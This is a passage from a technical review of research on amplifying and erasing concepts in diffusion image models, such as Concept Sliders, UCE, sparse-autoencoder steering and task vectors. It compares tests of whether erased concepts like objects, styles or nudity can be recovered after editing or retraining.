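
*Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single target with a pair of opposites, such as "old person" and "young person". The original weights W₀ stay fixed, and training changes only an adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + α · BA

A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights. If B has four columns and A has four rows, they have only 6,144 in total. The user sets α when generating a picture. A positive value makes the person older, a negative value makes them younger, and zero restores the original model.

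For a neutral prompt c and the opposites c₊ and c₋, the training goal is

g = ε̂_old(zₜ, c, t) + η · [ε̂_old(zₜ, c₊, t) − ε̂_old(zₜ, c₋, t)]

If the predictions are 0.30 for "person", 0.45 for "old person" and 0.20 for "young person", the goal at η = 1 is 0.30 + (0.45 − 0.20) = 0.55. The subtraction cancels whatever the two opposites have in common. This is an advantage over ESD, whose gap contains everything the prompt adds.

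The difference can still contain more than age. If the model draws old people mostly as white men, for example, the slider will also learn race and gender. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add up the differences for several pairs, each with the same race named on both sides. With this change, age edits altered the person's race or gender in 10 per cent of pictures, down from 36 per cent. The figure was 19 per cent when they trained full matrices instead of the thin ones.

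The sliders were compared with two other methods that edit a picture during generation. Prompt-to-Prompt adds a word such as "old" to the prompt and reuses the attention patterns of the original picture. Added guidance steers the unedited model with a second prompt. In the table, CLIP gain is the rise in the CLIP score for the desired attribute, and LPIPS is the distance from the original picture.

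| Attribute | CLIP gain: Prompt-to-Prompt | CLIP gain: added guidance | CLIP gain: slider | LPIPS: Prompt-to-Prompt | LPIPS: added guidance | LPIPS: slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.10 | 3.14 | 3.93 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 | 5.14 | 5.59 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.43 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Rusty | 7.67 | 6.67 | 7.60 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Sliders changed the rest of the picture least. But added guidance achieved 80 to 99 per cent of the slider's CLIP gain without new weights, so the original model could already produce most of the increase.

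The low LPIPS distances are also partly due to timing. The slider is off for the first denoising steps, which determine the layout, and on for the rest. Turning it on earlier strengthens the attribute but changes more of the picture.

A slider can also learn from pairs of pictures. The adapter is trained with a negative α on the "before" pictures and a positive α on the "after" pictures. A slider for eye size, which is hard to specify in words, increased the average eye area 2.75 times, close to the 2.84 times in the training pairs.

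### Better hands from the model's own predictions

Stable Diffusion XL often produces hands with missing or extra fingers. Gandikota and colleagues trained a slider to move images towards phrases such as "realistic hands, five fingers" and away from "poorly drawn hands". Raters judged the hands distorted in 62 per cent of 150 pictures made without the slider, and in 22 per cent of 150 pictures made with it from the same prompts and starting noise.

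This is better evidence of unused ability than the amplified chain saws were. CAD-Amplify scored its weights on photographs, but the hands slider was trained only on the model's own predictions for different phrases, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to draw better hands. The ordinary prompts may not have called for well-drawn hands, though, so the result doesn't show that particular weights were suppressing them. The study didn't test this by having raters also judge pictures made with the same phrases in the prompt.

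In 80.39 per cent of 250 pairs, most raters judged that a more general "repair" slider had made the picture more realistic. But FID improved when the slider moved in the opposite direction, towards more distortion, so using FID to set the slider would have moved it the wrong way.

### What a smooth response shows

Sliders work at many strengths. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) applies a similar idea to a newer model, where the sign of the adapter's strength determines whether the lights in a scene turn on or off. Random damage is a less plausible explanation when a concept grows and shrinks with the strength of the edit than when it disappears after a single edit.

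But being able to turn a concept up or down smoothly doesn't show where the model stores it. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gradually removes the greenery from a city park by raising a guidance scale, without editing any weights. *FreeSliders* (2025) also provides training-free sliders for images, audio and video. Nor does the small size of a trained slider show that the concept is stored in a small part of the model, because the slider's designers choose the width of its thin matrices in advance.

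### Raising an attribute with UCE

UCE can add something to a word's meaning as well as erase the word. For a profession c and attributes a₁, a₂ and so on, its new goal for the key and value matrices is

v = W_old · (c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …)

Here the strength of the edit mainly affects how often an attribute appears. The original Stable Diffusion drew women for only 6 per cent of "CEO" prompts. Adding some of the "female" vector to the "CEO" vector should raise that share, but the right amount differs between professions.

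Gandikota and colleagues therefore find each amount by trial and error. The program generates test pictures, uses CLIP to count men and women, adjusts the amounts and recalculates the matrices. Once a profession is within five percentage points of the desired share, the program moves it to the list of concepts to preserve, so that later edits disturb it less.

For 35 professions, the average deviation from an even gender split fell from 0.67 to 0.22, where 0 is an even split and 1 means that everyone has the same gender. This is a change from about 83:17 to 61:39. The deviation fell from 0.99 to 0.10 for sheriffs and from 0.78 to 0.20 for doctors. When the same edit also erased artists' styles and reduced nudity, the average was 0.27.

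These results are for the same cross-attention layers where Zaleska and colleagues' retraining barely reduced gender bias. The two studies used different prompts and measures, but their differing results are another reason not to judge a layer by one kind of edit.

Changing one attribute can also change others. The original model generated men for 48 per cent of prompts for "a black person" and 96 per cent for "a native american person", so raising the share of Native Americans in a profession could also raise the share of men. Even "successful" has this effect, since "person" gave 50 per cent men and "successful person" gave 88 per cent.

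### Adding and subtracting task vectors

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before extra training on a concept:

τ = θ_trained − θ_original

Adding a multiple of τ to the original weights should strengthen the concept, and subtracting one should weaken it. If training changes a weight from 0.40 to 0.44, its entry in τ is 0.04. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) makes the vectors by training on 500 images for 200 steps, and subtracts 1.75τ to erase a concept, which would change this weight to 0.40 − 0.07 = 0.33.

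Adding τ once gives back the trained model, so amplification at strength 1 is ordinary retraining. Subtracting τ, however, produces weights that never occurred in training, and it works only if the model responds to them in roughly the opposite way. Successful subtraction would therefore be stronger evidence than successful amplification that the concept varies steadily along this direction. It still wouldn't show where the concept is stored, because τ can change every weight a little. Amplifying with τ also has the same weakness as CAD-Amplify, because the training images can supply knowledge that the model didn't have.

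### Scaling features instead of weights

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so turning it up or down affects all of them. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. It is a second, smaller network trained to represent a layer's activations using only a few features out of many.

For the activation vector x of one image patch, the encoder calculates

v = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

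where b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A common version keeps only the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero, which gives z. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the activation.

Suppose the offset is zero, the direction for "horse" is (1, 0) and the direction for "grass" is (0.6, 0.8). A patch with 2 units of horse and 1 of grass has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Setting the horse feature to zero leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is 1 unit of grass.

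Researchers find the features for horses by comparing each feature's average share of all feature activity on pictures with and without horses. A feature with 6 per cent of the activity on horse pictures and 1 per cent on others scores 0.05. SAeUron (2025) applies this method to features that the autoencoder learned without labels, so a concept may be spread over several of them. SAEmnesia (2026) adds labels during training to tie each concept to one feature.

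Both methods erase a concept by multiplying its features by a negative number wherever they are unusually active. In the example, a multiplier of −3 changes the horse feature from 2 to −6 and the activation to (−5.4, 0.8). But the encoder never produces negative features, so the decoder was never trained on them. The new activation is also twice as long as the original and points in almost the opposite direction.

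### Detection works better than steering

Cassano and colleagues found the same problem in real models. At the median multiplier for each method, 27.6 per cent of SAeUron's activation values and 28 per cent of SAEmnesia's fell outside the original distribution. The activation vectors' lengths, normally around 100, reached about 1,000. In the example horse pictures, weaker multipliers left parts of the animal visible, while stronger ones ruined the image.

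Their alternative uses the features only as detectors. It finds the patches where the horse feature is active, then replaces the activations of those patches and their neighbours with activations from other, randomly chosen patches of the same picture. Every activation therefore comes from the model itself, and there is no multiplier to tune.

The table shows results for erasing objects on UnlearnCanvas. The average combines the benchmark's three scores, and the artifact columns give the share of pictures in which an image-reading model found defects. G-SAE is another kind of autoencoder trained with labels.

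| Autoencoder | Average: steering (%) | Average: replacement (%) | Artifacts: steering (%) | Artifacts: replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 82.29 | 84.35 | 57.0 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 91.51 | 93.45 | 49.8 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE | 89.94 | 95.33 | 43.1 | 22.5 |

Replacement produced much cleaner pictures, but it wasn't always better at removing objects. With SAEmnesia's features, it lowered the removal rate from 94.65 to 91.37 per cent but raised the average score, because it preserved the requested style more often. With an autoencoder for SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, each method removed the object in only about 14 per cent of cases.

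People noticed the defects more often than the image-reading model did. In a smaller set of pictures, 18 people found artifacts in 90.7 per cent of SAEmnesia's results and 10 per cent of those made by replacement. They favoured replacement in 885 of the 927 judgements where they had a preference.

Leaving the neighbouring patches unedited reduced removal with SAeUron's features from 85.37 to 49.12 per cent, so those patches must hold enough information about the object for the model to draw it again. The features show where a horse is appearing in the picture at one layer, but not which weights store what the model knows about horses.

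Steering can succeed when the layer suits the concept. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) adds a sparse autoencoder to the text encoder of a video model and learns during training which layer to use. It then subtracts the target concept's features at that layer, with adjustable strength. This reduced the share of frames with a French horn from 70.4 to 7.8 per cent, compared with 26.8 per cent for the best earlier method. The most effective layer differed between concepts. A negative strength would add French horns, which would be a simple test of amplification.

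### Adding a smile

*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used sparse features to add attributes to images. The models generate faces, churches or animals without a text prompt. The researchers trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle of the UNet, then used 1,000 real images per attribute to learn how each feature should shift the activations to produce, say, a smile. They kept only the most influential features and scaled their contribution by α.

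The shift is α times each feature's current activity, so a feature that is inactive in a given patch adds nothing there, however large α is. This could limit the method for objects that a model rarely generates.

To measure precision, He and colleagues divide the change in a classifier's score for the target attribute by the average change in its scores for other attributes. If the smile score changes by 4 and the others change by 1 on average, the ratio is 4. For smiles, CASL scored 4.465, the next-best method scored 3.359, and Concept Sliders scored 0.949. CASL's lead was much smaller for a big nose, where it scored 1.060 and Concept Sliders scored 1.035.

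The ratio does not account for the sign of the change, so an edit that removes smiles could score as well as one that adds them. Results also varied widely from picture to picture, with a standard deviation of 2.319 for CASL's smiles. Faces also lost some of their identity. Their similarity to the originals, measured by face recognition, was 0.943 when the model only reconstructed the face and 0.566 after the smile edit.

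### Direction and magnitude

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* gives a reason to doubt that a concept can be amplified in the most obvious way, by making the weights involved larger. In the demonstration described earlier, halving the key and value weights in cross-attention hardly affected pictures of a cat, while rotating each weight vector separately damaged them badly. Applying the same small rotation to all of a layer's weight vectors, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them, clearly changed the cat.

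The attention formula may explain why halving does so little. In the earlier example, the region received 12 per cent of the value of "photo" and 88 per cent of the value of "church". Halving the keys halves the scores, which changes these shares to 27 and 73 per cent. Halving the values weakens the total contribution, but "church" still dominates it. If later layers respond mainly to the direction of what they receive, they still treat it as "church". By contrast, a rotation by 30 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0.87, 0.50), which has the same length but a second component that was previously zero.

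If direction encodes the concept, doubling the weights may only repeat information that the later layers already have. It would also strengthen every other word in the prompt. The methods that successfully turn a concept up or down avoid both problems by scaling a difference specific to that concept. Raising a slider's strength changes the direction of the weights as well as their length. For example, doubling a row of weights (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which points the same way, but adding a slider's correction of (1, 0) at a strength of 2 gives (5, 4), which turns the row by about 14 degrees.

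The evidence for this is limited. The demonstration shows example pictures for one concept, without scores, and only shrinks the weights. Stable Diffusion draws cats very reliably, so half-strength weights may still have carried enough signal. Halving could matter more for a cassette player, which the model seldom draws recognisably. Length clearly matters at the extremes, since multiplying activations by ten produces artifacts.

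The same paper has more substantial results on erasure. Its method rotates each layer's outputs for the target towards those for an anchor concept, without changing their lengths. Across five kinds of object, CLIP still recognised the target in an average of 4.61 per cent of pictures, compared with 14.00 per cent for UCE. Both methods preserved about 98.5 per cent of the other objects. Changing the outputs' directions was therefore enough to erase these concepts, but this doesn't rule out amplifying a concept by changing lengths.

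A direct test would use an object that the model draws badly, such as a cassette player. One edit would lengthen the value vector for "cassette player", and another would move it the same distance by turning it towards the vector for a more detailed description. If only the second edit produced more recognisable cassette players, the vector's direction would be a better explanation than its length for amplification too.

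## Testing what an erased model still contains

When a prompt for a church no longer produces one, the model may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may have kept that ability and lost only its connection to the word. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with ordinary prompts, so they try to recover the erased concept in other ways, such as giving the model part of a picture, changing its activations or training it further. These methods can also add information about the concept, so a church that reappears doesn't always show that the edited model had kept the concept.

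### Changing the guidance or the concept itself

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues propose two mechanisms of erasure. Guidance-based avoidance steers the model away from the concept when a prompt names it, but leaves the concept in the model. Destruction-based removal makes pictures of the concept unlikely even without a prompt. Bayes' rule separates the two:

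P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)

Avoidance changes P(c | x), which is how strongly the model associates picture x with the prompt c, while destruction changes P(x), which is how likely the model is to produce x with no prompt.

Suppose 1 per cent of a model's unprompted pictures show a church, and the word "church" makes each of those pictures 900 times as likely relative to the rest. The word then raises the odds of a church from 1:99 to 900:99, a probability of about 90 per cent. One edit reduces the factor of 900 to 1, so the word has no effect. Another keeps the factor at 900 but makes unprompted churches a thousand times rarer. In the last column, a half-finished picture replaces the word and favours churches by the same factor of 900.

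| Model | Churches with no prompt (%) | With the word "church" (%) | With a half-finished church (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Word made useless | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Churches made rare | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In these invented figures, the two edited models give nearly the same results when the prompt names a church, and differ noticeably only when something other than the name indicates one.

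### Finishing a picture that the original model began

Lu and colleagues adapted a test from *Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) and ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects and three artists' styles. The original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps for a picture of the erased object or style, and the erased model finishes the picture. Classifiers then check whether the object or style appears.

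Two of the seven methods compared have not yet appeared in this report. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the loss on pictures of the target concept. STEREO searches for inputs that still produce the concept after an erasure, then trains the model not to produce it from those inputs.

| Method | Target from a prompt (%) | Target after a 5-step start (%) | Target after a 10-step start (%) | Unrelated concepts (%) |
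|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

The original model draws the target in 78.0 per cent of cases. With a 10-step start, UCE's models recover most of that ability, while those edited by gradient ascent recover almost none. UCE's result makes sense because its edit leaves every convolution and self-attention layer unchanged. Once the outline of a church is in the latent, those layers can continue it with little influence from the word "church".

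However, the partly formed picture also supplies information about the concept, because the early denoising steps determine the layout. Even a model that had never learned about churches might turn the outline of one into an image that a classifier labels as a church. The models edited by gradient ascent started from the same partly formed pictures and mostly failed to produce the erased concept, so the starting picture alone isn't always enough.

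Those models had also become worse at unrelated concepts, with accuracy about 30 per cent lower than that of UCE's models. But an equal drop in UCE's completion rate would have left it at about 43 per cent, far above the 3.2 per cent that those models achieved. Most of the damage was therefore specific to the erased concept. Having the same models finish pictures of unrelated objects would test this directly.

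### Filling in a missing region

For the inpainting test, Lu and colleagues blanked out part of a picture of the target and had the erased model fill the gap. Classifiers detected the target in 61.7 per cent of the results after gradient ascent and 69.1 per cent after UCE, compared with 77.7 per cent for the original model. All three rates are high because the classifiers were given the whole picture, including the parts the researchers had left in place.

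CLIP scores for the filled region alone are more informative. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and ESD-u 23.9. Lu and colleagues classify ESD-u as avoidance and gradient ascent as destruction, but by this measure ESD-u put less of the target into the gap, so where a method falls between the two mechanisms depends partly on the test. The task vector method did well in the completion test, but its model still filled in a recognisable version of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

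### Extra noise and replacement pictures

Another test adds random noise while generating several pictures, then keeps the one CLIP rates closest to the erased concept. After erasure with ESD-u, the concept appeared in 27.7 per cent of the chosen pictures, compared with 1.0 per cent with an ordinary prompt. After erasure with UCE, it appeared in 21.9 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent.

Choosing among several pictures accounts for some of this increase. If each attempt succeeds 4.4 per cent of the time, at least one of seven independent attempts succeeds 27 per cent of the time, which is enough to explain UCE's result. At ESD-u's 1.0 per cent per attempt, the figure would be only 7 per cent, so the noise does seem to uncover something in ESD-u's models.

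The images an erased model draws in place of the target give another hint. *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, an earlier workshop paper by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, reports that gradient ascent and task vectors tend to produce the same replacement repeatedly, while the two versions of ESD produce varied pictures. Their explanation is that after a concept is destroyed, the prompt still steers the model towards the target, and the model produces the nearest thing it can still draw. The original model could already draw these replacements, so the edit did not create them.

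This pattern is suggestive but isn't enough to classify a method. Redirecting a concept to a specific anchor, such as Superman to Batman, would also produce a consistent replacement without destroying anything.

The conference version adds a test in which a separate classifier, trained to recognise the target in partly formed latents, steers each step of generation. Lu and colleagues report that this revealed traces of the target even in models that had withstood other tests. But the classifier has itself learned what the target looks like, and its steering passes some of that information to the model. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2025) and other research on adversarial inputs have also found that many erased models can still produce the target from unusual inputs.

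### Why thorough removal damages other concepts

Across the seven methods, the models that better preserved unrelated concepts also tended to complete a picture of the erased target more often, with a rank correlation of 0.93. UCE had 75.0 per cent accuracy on unrelated concepts and completed the target 62.1 per cent of the time, while the figures for gradient ascent were 52.2 and 3.2 per cent.

The two mechanisms suggest a reason. Redirecting a word only requires changing how the model responds to that word and closely related words. An edit that makes churches unlikely under any input has to change how the model denoises pictures of churches. Those pictures contain walls, windows and sky, which also appear in many other pictures, so changing the weights that help denoise these shared features affects the other pictures too.

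The trade-off varies by method. STEREO damaged unrelated concepts about as much as gradient ascent did, but completed the target far more often. The task vector method did better than STEREO on both measures. The results cover only one strength per method, and a stronger UCE edit or a weaker gradient-ascent edit would give different figures. Running every method at several strengths and comparing completion rates at equal accuracy on unrelated concepts would show how much of the difference comes from the method itself.

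### SAE-Audit: adding back the missing activity

The completion test gives the model part of a picture. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) give it activations instead. Their method, SAE-Audit, compares the original and edited models using sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as a few active features.

They train the autoencoders on the original model only, then run both models on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog". For each feature, they calculate how much of the response to that difference remains:

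R = (difference in the edited model) / (difference in the original model)

SAE-Audit limits R to values between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature averages 3.0 for cats and 1.0 for dogs in the original model, and 1.4 and 1.2 in the edited one. The gap between cats and dogs falls from 2.0 to 0.2, so R = 0.2/2.0 = 0.1, and the edit has removed nine tenths of the response. While the edited model draws new scenes, SAE-Audit adds the original response back to the features that weakened most, without changing the prompt or the weights. As a control, it does the same with randomly chosen features.

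The study covers 13 concepts and six erasure methods, including ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, SPEED and MACE. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough pictures in which the original model drew the target and the edited one didn't. A combination counts as recovered if an automatic detector finds the target at least 20 percentage points more often than with random features and the difference is statistically significant.

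| Kind of concept | Combinations tested | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 21 |
| Nudity | 5 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |
| Artists' styles | 19 | 5 |

Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 cases, and styles and copyrighted content returned in 14 of 39. In all five cases where a style returned, it was Seurat's.

These counts come from a lenient method, because Shi and colleagues used two rules for choosing layers and counted a combination if either rule worked. One rule alone recovered 22 of the 67, and the other recovered 37. The researchers also made some choices after seeing test results, and they describe this part of the study as exploratory.

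The low count for styles doesn't show that erasure removes styles more completely. SAE-Audit, which adds selected features, recovered the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner in none of 14 combinations. When Shi and colleagues instead added the plain average difference between activations, the brushwork returned in 9 of the 14. A failure to recover a concept may therefore be due more to the intervention than to the concept's absence from the model.

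### Weaker results in new tests

A detector can also accept pictures that show only part of the concept or omit something else in the prompt. Some pictures contained cat fur but no cat, and in others a recovered bicycle filled the frame and left out the person the prompt had asked for. Three people therefore rated pictures from a model in which UCE had erased cats. Both a recognisable cat and the requested scene appeared in 10 of 20 pictures with SAE-Audit, 1 of 20 with random features, and 16 of 20 from the original model.

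Shi and colleagues then fixed the whole procedure in advance and tested the model with the cat concept erased on new scenes. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures with SAE-Audit and in none of 48 with random features. The difference, 14.6 percentage points, was below their threshold of 20. But the original model produced only 21 detectable cats in these scenes, so the intervention restored about a third of the original model's success rate.

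The result on FLUX was even weaker. After another method had erased English springer spaniels from a fast version of the model, the detector found the breed in 11 of 48 pictures with SAE-Audit, 8 with random features and 6 with no intervention. The detector's average confidence rose slightly more with the selected features than with random ones, but a difference of three pictures is weak evidence that SAE-Audit works on diffusion transformers.

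### What a response to borrowed activity shows

The main limitation of SAE-Audit is that the activity it adds comes from the original model. In the earlier stereo example, playing a recorded signal of the bell into the cable brings the sound back even when the disc is blank. Likewise, a cat that appears after the intervention may come from the added activity, so it doesn't prove that the edited model retained the concept.

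The borrowed activity could introduce a cat even when the prompt was for something else. In one of their own checks, they applied the cat intervention to a cat-erased model while prompting it for dogs. The detector found a cat in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 2 of 40 without the intervention. For prompts about trucks, it found a cat in 5 of 40.

A response still shows that the rest of the network can turn the signal into a picture of a cat. Five of the six methods change only cross-attention, so this is unsurprising for them. The audit recovered 5 of 13 concepts after ESD-u, which changes the other layers instead, and 8 of 13 after ESD-x. This fits the idea that ESD-u does more damage to the parts of the network that draw the concept, but the difference is small and could have other causes.

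### Retraining on the erased concept

Further training can also bring a concept back, but the result is hard to interpret if the training targets that concept. *Erased or Dormant?* reports two such experiments on ten objects. One trains the erased model with the reversed ESD objective, and the other fine-tunes it with DreamBooth on photographs of the object. The original model's average accuracy on these objects was 74.9 per cent.

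| Erasure method | After erasure (%) | After reversed ESD (%) | After training on photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

Five artists' styles showed a similar pattern. After ESD, their average CLIP similarity fell from 0.219 to 0.093, and reversed ESD brought it back to 0.217.

The paper concludes that the erasures had suppressed the concepts without removing them. The results from training on photographs are poor evidence for this, because DreamBooth can also teach a model to draw a particular cat it has never seen. This training didn't always restore the erased concept. After erasure with UCE, the model still drew golf balls in 68.5 per cent of pictures, and training on photographs of golf balls reduced this to 15.0 per cent.

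Reversed ESD uses no photographs, so its success is more interesting. However, the paper's formula leaves unclear whether the noise predictions in the training goal come from the erased model or the original. If they come from the original, the training may copy the concept back in. Running the same training on a model that had never learned the object would show how much the erased model contributes.

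### Retraining on something else

Stronger evidence comes from training on images that don't include the erased concept. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. Separately, they erased cars, ships and birds together and then trained on other objects. The table shows how often the erased concepts appeared before and after this training for four of the seven methods. EraseDiff is another method based on retraining.

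| Method | Celebrities before (%) | Celebrities after (%) | Objects before (%) | Objects after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

If an erased actor's face returns after the model is trained on photographs of other people, information about that face must have survived the erasure somewhere in the weights, because the new photographs don't show what the actor looks like. This is better evidence of retention than the audit or the completion test because the inference doesn't depend on activations or predictions from the original model.

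Sometimes an erased concept reappeared when the prompt named a different one. After further training, a model asked for a photo of an airplane drew a car, one of the objects that MACE had erased. *The Illusion of Unlearning* also reports that erased concepts return after training with general or unrelated prompts.

UCE models hardly changed in these experiments, although they were the most likely to finish a picture of the target. Finishing a picture tests whether the rest of the network can still draw the concept, while this kind of retraining tests whether later changes to the weights undo the edit. UCE redirects the concept's name, and this change can survive retraining even though the layers that draw the object are intact.

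### Why unrelated training can undo an erasure

Suriyakumar and colleagues use a simplified, linear diffusion model to explain why erased concepts return. Erasure in this model removes the weights' effect along certain directions. If later training pushes the weights in a direction that overlaps with any of these, some activity returns there. For example, if the erased direction is (1, 0) and training on new pictures pushes the weights along (0.6, 0.8), the push has a component of 0.6 in the erased direction, whereas a push along (0, 1) would have none.

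The theorem gives a minimum size for this change, but it doesn't show that the change leads back to the old concept. It also assumes a linear model, and real diffusion models aren't linear.

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked inside Stable Diffusion for the reason erased concepts return. They erased guns, then used DreamBooth to teach the model a particular dog. After the dog training, the share of test pictures showing guns rose from 2 to 24 per cent in the model erased with ESD, but only from 8 to 10 per cent in the one erased with UCE. Some attention heads change little during ordinary fine-tuning. In the erased models that had learned the dog, the outputs of these stable heads were closer to the original model's than the outputs of other heads were.

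Li and colleagues inferred that erasure should avoid changing the stable heads, because later training tends to restore them. They tested this by protecting different sets of heads while erasing the concept of guns with their own method.

| Heads protected during erasure | Guns before later training (%) | Guns after later training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34 |
| 30 most stable | 0 | 6 |
| 30 at random | 2 | 4 |
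| 30 least stable | 0 | 4 |

Protecting heads helped a great deal, but on these prompts it didn't matter which ones. The rates are all multiples of 2 per cent, so the last three results may differ by only one picture. On a harder set of prompts, protecting the stable heads gave the best result, 16 per cent compared with 42 for random heads and 38 for the least stable. But it already had the lowest rate before the later training, which raised the three rates by similar amounts, 6, 8 and 10 points. The experiment is clearer evidence for limiting which weights an erasure changes than for the explanation based on stable heads.

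### A small network with readable weights

Researchers can't tell whether a concept remains in a large image model just by reading its weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks where this is possible. The networks learn logical formulas made of several clauses, such as "x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄ are all true, or x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈ are all true". Each clause stands for a concept, and its pattern is visible in the first layer's weights.

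Researchers erased a clause by gradient ascent, with a task vector, or by distillation (training another network to imitate the first on data without that clause). All three methods made the network stop detecting the clause. The researchers then trained the networks only on examples of the other clauses and counted how often detection of the erased clause returned to 80 per cent.

| Erasure method | Change in the clause's weight pattern | Clause returned (% of runs) |
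|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 46 |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 83 |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 0 |

The middle column gives the cosine distance from the original pattern, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. Gradient ascent and task vectors stopped the network from reporting the clause but left its pattern almost intact. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* describes a similar effect in classifiers, where many methods seem to succeed mainly because the last layer's features no longer line up with the part that assigns the labels.

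Kodama and colleagues also checked whether the later training changed the weights at random or reversed the erasure. They measured how much of each change lay along the line between the erased and original weights. The average was between 0.91 and 1.00 after task-vector erasure, with similar results for gradient ascent. For a clause with four variables, a random change would average about 0.42. This measure doesn't distinguish movement towards the original weights from movement away from them, but the erased clauses returned, which indicates that the weights moved back.

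The label "destruction" may not always fit gradient ascent, which seemed to destroy concepts in Lu and colleagues' image models but barely altered the clause's pattern in Kodama and colleagues' networks. Kodama and colleagues had tuned it to preserve the other clauses, whereas in the image models it had badly damaged unrelated concepts. How thoroughly a method removes something may therefore depend as much on the size of the edit as on the method.

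Distillation produces a network whose weights show no trace of the original pattern, a comparison the image experiments lack. Training this network on the other clauses never restored the missing one, and neither did training on all the clauses together within the time allowed. The missing clause came back only when the network was trained on that clause alone. An equivalent for images would be a small diffusion model trained from scratch without pictures of churches. If it completed half-drawn churches or responded to activity copied into it as often as an erased model does, those tests would not be detecting what the erased model had retained.
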